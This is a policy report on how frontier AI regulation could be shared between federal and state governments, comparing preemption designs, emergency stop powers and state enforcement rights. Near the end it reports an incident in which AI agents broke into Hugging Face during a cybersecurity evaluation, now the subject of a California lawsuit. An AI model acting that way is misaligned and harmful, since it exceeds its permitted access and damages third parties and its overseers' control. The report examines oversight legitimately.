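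### California and the example's predictions

In the example, State A refused a costly rule on training. California was the first state to pass a frontier safety law, even though it is the main host of frontier developers and has only about 12% of the American population.

The cost of the law may explain part of this. Suppose SB 53 saved the country $300 million and cost developers $30 million. State A would gain $36 million and lose $24 million, so it would accept the law. The same comparison could lead it to reject SB 1047. But nobody knows the real benefits of either measure, so it is easy to choose figures that fit what California did.

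The example also leaves out reasons a host state might act. Californian legislators may care about people elsewhere or want to shape the national rules. Developers depend on skilled workers who live around San Francisco, which makes a threat to leave less credible.

Illinois and New York fit the prediction for State B somewhat better. Illinois requires audits that California does not, and New York's legislature at first voted to ban the release of unreasonably risky models. But most states with few developers have no law on frontier AI. They already get part of the benefit of California's law, so they lose less by waiting than the example implies.

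Some states have made light regulation of AI part of their appeal to business. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 allows the government to restrict the private use of computing power only when necessary for a compelling public interest. Texas lets companies test AI products for up to three years without following some state rules. Neither state repealed a frontier safety law to attract a developer. Dozens of states exempt data centres from sales tax, so competition for AI investment is much easier to see in taxes than in safety rules.

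Fear of losing investment has nevertheless affected laws on the use of AI, where the example implied little conflict. When Governor Youngkin vetoed Virginia's bill on high-risk AI in 2025, his stated reasons included harm to jobs and business investment. The bill covered companies doing business in Virginia, so a company could not have avoided it merely by moving its headquarters. Officials in the environmental surveys likewise worried about relocation, even though they ranked other influences on companies higher.

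National governments face similar incentives. The United States has about 4% of the world's population and hosts many of the leading frontier developers, so it bears much of the cost of strict rules, while most of the people those rules protect live abroad. Australia is closer to State B, with many users and few frontier developers, and it is planning standards that would apply to American companies. If Congress took over the regulation of frontier safety from California, it would consider the benefits to all Americans but would still have little reason to consider the benefits to Australians.

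## Sharing authority between two levels

Environmental, tax and consumer law offer several compromises between a national AI law that displaces every state rule and one that leaves them all in place. Suppose Congress made frontier developers report serious incidents within 72 hours, as the July FRONTIER Act would, and California wanted reports within 24 hours. The compromise Congress chose would determine what California and Ohio could do.

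| Device | California | Ohio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National minimum | May require reports within 24 hours | May choose any deadline shorter than 72 hours |
| Permission for one state | May require 24 hours if a federal agency approves | May copy California's 24 hours or keep the national 72 |
| National backstop | May run its own system if it is strict enough | May do nothing, and the national rule applies |
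| Right to deviate | May choose any deadline, even two weeks | The same |
| Temporary bar | Must wait until the bar expires | The same |

### A national minimum

On 19 November 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs (Democrat), Don Beyer (Democrat) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents, and would give the federal government emergency power over dangerous models. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy, who represents Utah, said it left room for states to set their own safeguards. The sponsors were still seeking expert advice on the bill's text.

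Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act the same day, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The July version barred new state duties on three subjects, so Trahan would have to rewrite its section 9 to make the federal rules a minimum.

The White House and much of the industry want a single rule instead. The July bill's sponsors also promised developers "a single, clear national standard", as Trahan put it in the release from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office. OpenAI accepts much of what the states have done, and objects more to the differences between their laws than to the content. In June it proposed a "reverse federalism", under which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into national law (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* adds that, until Congress acts,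 states can create a national standard in practice by passing laws that mirror one another.

A better reason for uniformity, given in a Lawfare essay during the debate over California's SB 1047, is that one state's rules on developing models affect the whole country.

Supporters of a federal minimum reply that Congress may set a single national rule too low and then fail to update it. In September ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, asked the Senate for a strong minimum that states could exceed. They wrote that Congress should not trade strong state laws for "weaker federal standards". They also wanted the government to set binding safety standards itself, because a minimum does little if each company can decide what it means.

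A national minimum keeps states from being too lenient, but they can still be too strict. If a state with a market too large to abandon delayed every model release by six months, developers would probably delay releases in every other state too. A shorter deadline for reporting incidents would place almost no burden on people in other states. Congress could therefore let states exceed the minimum on reports and penalties while keeping one national procedure for testing models before release.

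### California's permission to be stricter

The Clean Air Act uses a different compromise for cars. Since 1967 federal law has barred states from setting their own emission standards for new vehicles, except for California, which already had such standards. California must ask the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a waiver. The EPA must grant it unless California's finding that its standards are at least as protective overall as the federal ones was arbitrary, California does not need the standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or manufacturers cannot feasibly meet them in time. Since 1977 other states have been able to adopt California's standards if they copy them exactly and give manufacturers two years' notice, so carmakers face at most two sets of standards.

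The EPA has granted California more than 100 waivers, and more than a dozen states have copied at least some of its standards. California required carmakers to install computers that detect faults in emission controls, and national rules followed in the 1990s. Other trials went badly, such as California's 1990 order that 2% of large carmakers' sales in 1998 be emission-free. The state dropped the early targets in 1996 because batteries were not good enough, and the rest of the country learned from the mistake without having to repeat it.

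The arrangement's weakness is that California needs approval from a national government that may oppose its policy. The EPA under President George W. Bush refused a waiver for greenhouse gas standards, and the Obama administration granted it in 2009. The first Trump administration withdrew part of another waiver in 2019, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022.

In 2025 Congress passed three resolutions cancelling waivers for California's newest rules on cars and trucks, including a rule that would have ended sales of new cars running only on petrol by 2035. Trump signed them on 12 June. Congress used the Congressional Review Act, which lets it cancel a recent federal agency rule with a simple majority in the Senate and stops the agency from issuing a similar one. Congress's auditors had concluded that a waiver is not a rule, and the Senate's parliamentarian agreed, but the Senate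 voted on the resolutions anyway.

California and ten other states sued the same day. They argued that Congress had used the wrong procedure, while the federal government relied on a clause in the Congressional Review Act that limits court review. Truck makers then sued California to stop it from enforcing its standards, and the Justice Department joined them. In October 2025 a federal judge temporarily barred the state from enforcing an agreement in which manufacturers had promised to follow its truck rules whatever happened in court. Manufacturers had to plan new models without knowing which standards would apply, the uncertainty the two-standard system was meant to prevent.

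Congress could let California set stricter AI rules than the federal ones and let other states adopt identical rules. But California's special treatment for cars is based on its unusually bad smog, and an AI model that helps with biological weapons threatens Ohio as much as California. A better reason to choose California would be that it has many of the developers and the most experience with a frontier AI law.

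Letting California set stricter rules under a federal waiver would work better for products than for frontier models. Because of the California effect, a stricter Californian rule on training would probably become the national one unless the federal government vetoed it. Congress could reduce the risk of political reversals by writing California's permission into the statute instead of requiring a waiver for each new rule, though a later Congress could still repeal it.

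### A national rule where a province has none

The Canadian carbon pricing law that the Supreme Court upheld in 2021 first let provinces design their own systems, such as British Columbia's carbon tax or Quebec's market in emission permits. The federal cabinet then decided whether each system was strict enough. Where it was not, the cabinet could impose a federal charge on fuel, a federal pricing system for large industrial emitters, or both. Most of the money went back to the province it came from.

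For several years this got provinces to act. Ontario and New Brunswick, for example, replaced the federal industrial system with their own, which let them keep control of the details while factories still paid for emissions. Privacy law's "substantially similar" test relies on the same incentive.

The fuel charge depended on the national government's continued support. In October 2023 the government exempted heating oil for three years, which mainly helped the Atlantic provinces. Saskatchewan, where most homes use natural gas, responded by refusing to collect the charge on gas heating. In April 2025 Prime Minister Mark Carney's government cut the fuel charge to zero but kept industrial pricing. Saskatchewan suspended its industrial price at the same time, and Ottawa did not immediately replace it with the federal one. Alberta froze its price at C$95 a tonne the following month, then agreed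 in a November 2025 memorandum with Ottawa to work towards an effective price of C$130.

A national backstop could suit rules on how AI is used. Parliament could require an explanation of automated decisions and exempt provinces whose own law gives equivalent protection. Quebec would keep its Law 25, and the national rule would apply in a province that had none. Parliament could do this only where it has the power to legislate, so it could not simply regulate every provincial landlord.

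For frontier models, someone would first have to decide which province's system counted. If a developer trained a model in Ontario and sold it in Alberta, both provinces might claim to supervise the developer. The national government would also have to judge whether a province's tests were as good as its own, which takes nearly as much expertise as running them. With so few frontier developers, one national system would be simpler.

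### A right to deviate

Germany's Basic Law lets the Länder replace certain national rules with their own. Article 72(3), added in 2006, covers subjects that include hunting, nature conservation, regional planning, water management and university admissions, though the Länder cannot deviate on parts of some of these subjects. National laws on these subjects normally take effect no sooner than six months after publication, so that a Land has time to prepare a different one. If both levels legislate, the more recent law prevails in that Land, so the national parliament can respond with a new law and the Land can deviate again.

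The endless exchange of laws that critics feared when the reform passed has not happened, and most deviations in nature conservation and water law have concerned details. The Länder have gone much further on property tax, which a 2019 amendment added to the list. The national model values both land and buildings. Baden-Württemberg taxes only the value of the land. Bavaria uses the area of the land and building, regardless of value, while Hamburg, Hesse and Lower Saxony combine area with some measure of location. The other eleven Länder kept the national model, though some changed its rates. A company with offices in Munich and Stuttgart therefore has to declare different information for each.

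AI is not on the Article 72(3) list, and adding it would take a two-thirds majority in both chambers. Even then, a Land could not deviate from the EU's AI Act. Another federation could still give its states a right to deviate on matters such as AI in schools, where a state's bad choice mostly harms its own voters. That right would be a poor design for rules on training AI models because states could use it to set weaker rules. State A in the earlier example, which hosted most of the developers and preferred no rule, could use it to have none.

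### Preemption with an end date

The June draft's bar on state laws would have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed it. In principle, an end date helps when nobody knows which rules will be needed, because it limits how long a mistake can last.

Two American precedents suggest that temporary preemption tends to become permanent. In 1998 Congress barred new state taxes on internet access for three years. It renewed the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016. In 1996 Congress barred stricter state laws on several aspects of credit reporting until 2004, then removed the end date a few weeks before the bar would have expired. In exchange, consumers got a free credit report every year, among other things. An end date can give opponents of preemption bargaining power even if the states never recover their authority.

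Bullock worries most about the state laws that the June draft would have prevented in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when models will be more capable and legislatures may be willing to pass rules they would have rejected in 2026. An end date does not address that concern, because three years is a long time in AI. It partly addresses Bullock's other fear, that Congress would pass one adequate law for 2026 and never improve it, because companies that wanted uniform rules would have to persuade Congress to act again once the bar expired.

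The June bar applied to making state laws as well as enforcing them, so opponents might have challenged a law that California passed in the second year to take effect in the fourth. California would have had a good defense under *Murphy*, because Congress can't dictate what a state legislature enacts. A clearer clause would bar only enforcement and let states pass laws in advance.

The July bill dropped the end date and covered fewer subjects. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, praised the narrower preemption and the auditing rules in a statement published by Capitol Releases. A narrow bar on state laws with no end date is probably better for the states than a broad temporary one, as long as the federal government actually regulates the listed subjects. If the Commerce Department neglected those subjects, the states would be better off with the broader bar, because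 it would expire.

### Expertise and willingness

Bullock argues for national oversight mainly because, in practice, only the federal government could carry out the complicated interventions that AI might require. AI may have very serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two. The federal government is responsible for national security and has far more staff, money and experience than any state. An agency can't build the necessary expertise in a few months, so Bullock wants that work to start before an emergency.

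Writing detailed regulations is a large part of this expertise, and the Commerce Department has decades of practice at it, far more than any state agency. The June draft would also have authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and moved it out of its parent standards institute, which does not regulate companies. The federal government also has an advantage in security work. In June the White House ordered a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency, to test before release how well frontier models can carry out cyberattacks. The National Security Agency has secret knowledge of such attacks that a state agency could not easily match.

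But an agency can have expertise and still be unwilling to act. Bullock concedes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns and might not make the new system a priority. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the federal government has "actively opposed" state attempts to regulate frontier AI. Bullock argues that Congress should create the legal powers anyway, so that they exist when an official wants to use them. That is sensible, but it doesn't justify removing the states' powers in the meantime.

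Banking shows the danger of preempting state law when the national regulator is reluctant to act. In 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks and is funded by their fees, exempted them from state laws against abusive mortgages. The exemption alone did not cause the 2008 crisis, since many of the worst loans came from other lenders. But Congress concluded that the agency had gone too far, and in 2010 it narrowed the agency's power to override state law and let state attorneys general enforce the new national consumer regulator's rules against national banks.

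Bullock's argument about capacity makes a convincing case for a strong national agency. The banking example suggests that states should be able to enforce the agency's rules when the agency does not.

### Emergency orders

On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its model Fable 5, because of concern about the model's cyber capabilities. According to Bullock, this forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public entirely. The order showed that the federal government could stop a model nationwide within days, which no state can do. Bullock is less sure that the order was lawful, because Congress had not designed export controls for such a case and Anthropic had no opportunity to contest the decision first.

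The July U.S. House of Representatives bill would replace such improvisation with a procedure. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". If the Secretary served a provisional order on 1 March, the developer would have until 11 March to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order would lapse by 15 April unless the Secretary issued a final one. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding.

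Courts could not review the provisional order until a final one existed, except on constitutional grounds. A developer could therefore lose six weeks of business because of a mistaken order. The draft that Anthropic circulated in October would make the government prove the danger to a court first, so a dangerous model could cause harm while the case was being argued. Under the July bill, breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

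The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, which gives the Secretary little guidance on how likely or how near the catastrophe must be. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* makes this criticism of the federal proposals and of California's. It also points out that perhaps nobody has tested whether a shutdown would work. Before making a final finding, the Secretary must apply any assessment methods the department has published, but the bill doesn't require the department to publish any.

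Section 8 would also be the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Another order like the one against Fable 5 would be unenforceable if such a risk were its main reason. The government might avoid this limit by giving a different reason, such as keeping a useful technology from a foreign rival.

The clause does not bind states, and stop orders are not among the three subjects closed to them, so California could argue that it may still order a developer in San Francisco to halt training. In November the state published recommendations for its own baseline standards and emergency powers. If Commerce had examined and cleared the same model, a court might well find that California's order conflicted with the federal scheme. Congress could prevent this dispute by letting a state impose a short stop, perhaps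 72 hours, while Commerce decides.

A bill from Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). If Congress passed both bills without reconciling them, even the two federal departments could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

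### Shared reports and lawsuits

The July bill would give states a larger role in enforcing rules than in making them. The table shows how the bill handles each of the six tasks from the start of the report.

| Task | National government | States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Setting rules | Commerce sets minimum requirements for safety frameworks | No new duties in the three listed subjects |
| Demanding information | Commerce receives incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Attorneys general who opt in can receive them too |
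| Testing | Commerce licenses private assessors and can order extra assessments | Cannot require their own outside audits of catastrophic risk |
| Ordering a stop | Commerce issues emergency orders | Unclear |
| Punishing | The US attorney general sues | Attorneys general who opt in can sue, but not over emergency orders |
| Compensating | Licensed assessors are immune except for wilful misconduct | General state law mostly continues to apply |

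A state that opted in could see what developers tell Commerce about their unreleased models. The largest developers would also have to send participating states their assessors' reports, with sensitive passages removed. A state could ask Commerce to review a removal it considered excessive. Only federal officials would have a right to the full reports and the supporting evidence, so a state might receive a warning without the details it needs to act.

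A participating state attorney general could sue for up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation, and ask a court to order compliance. The state would normally have to notify the federal government first. If the US attorney general had already sued over the same violation, the state would have to wait, and a later federal suit would pause the state's case. The state could proceed if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits.

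These rules protect a developer from several simultaneous lawsuits and let a state go ahead alone if the federal government does nothing. But a federal government that wanted to protect the developer could sue, settle for a small penalty and, if the settlement counted as a binding resolution, end the states' claims as well. Congress could reduce that risk by letting participating states object to a settlement before a judge approves it.

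California has already sued OpenAI without any of these powers. The suit, filed on 16 November 2026, concerns a July incident in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Federal officials had no national AI statute under which to bring a comparable case.

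The suit concerns conduct before release, so a state can try to police development through the courts even if it lacks the expertise to write testing rules. Both the June draft and the July bill would leave room for such a claim under general law, but much less room for one that relied on a state's frontier statute.

However, lawsuits are a slow form of oversight because they begin after the damage. Judges also have no detailed public standard for deciding whether safeguards were adequate. A federal rule could supply that standard and get information to the state sooner. If the July bill had been fully in force, OpenAI would probably have had to report the incident to Commerce as a loss of control within 72 hours, and California could have received the report too.
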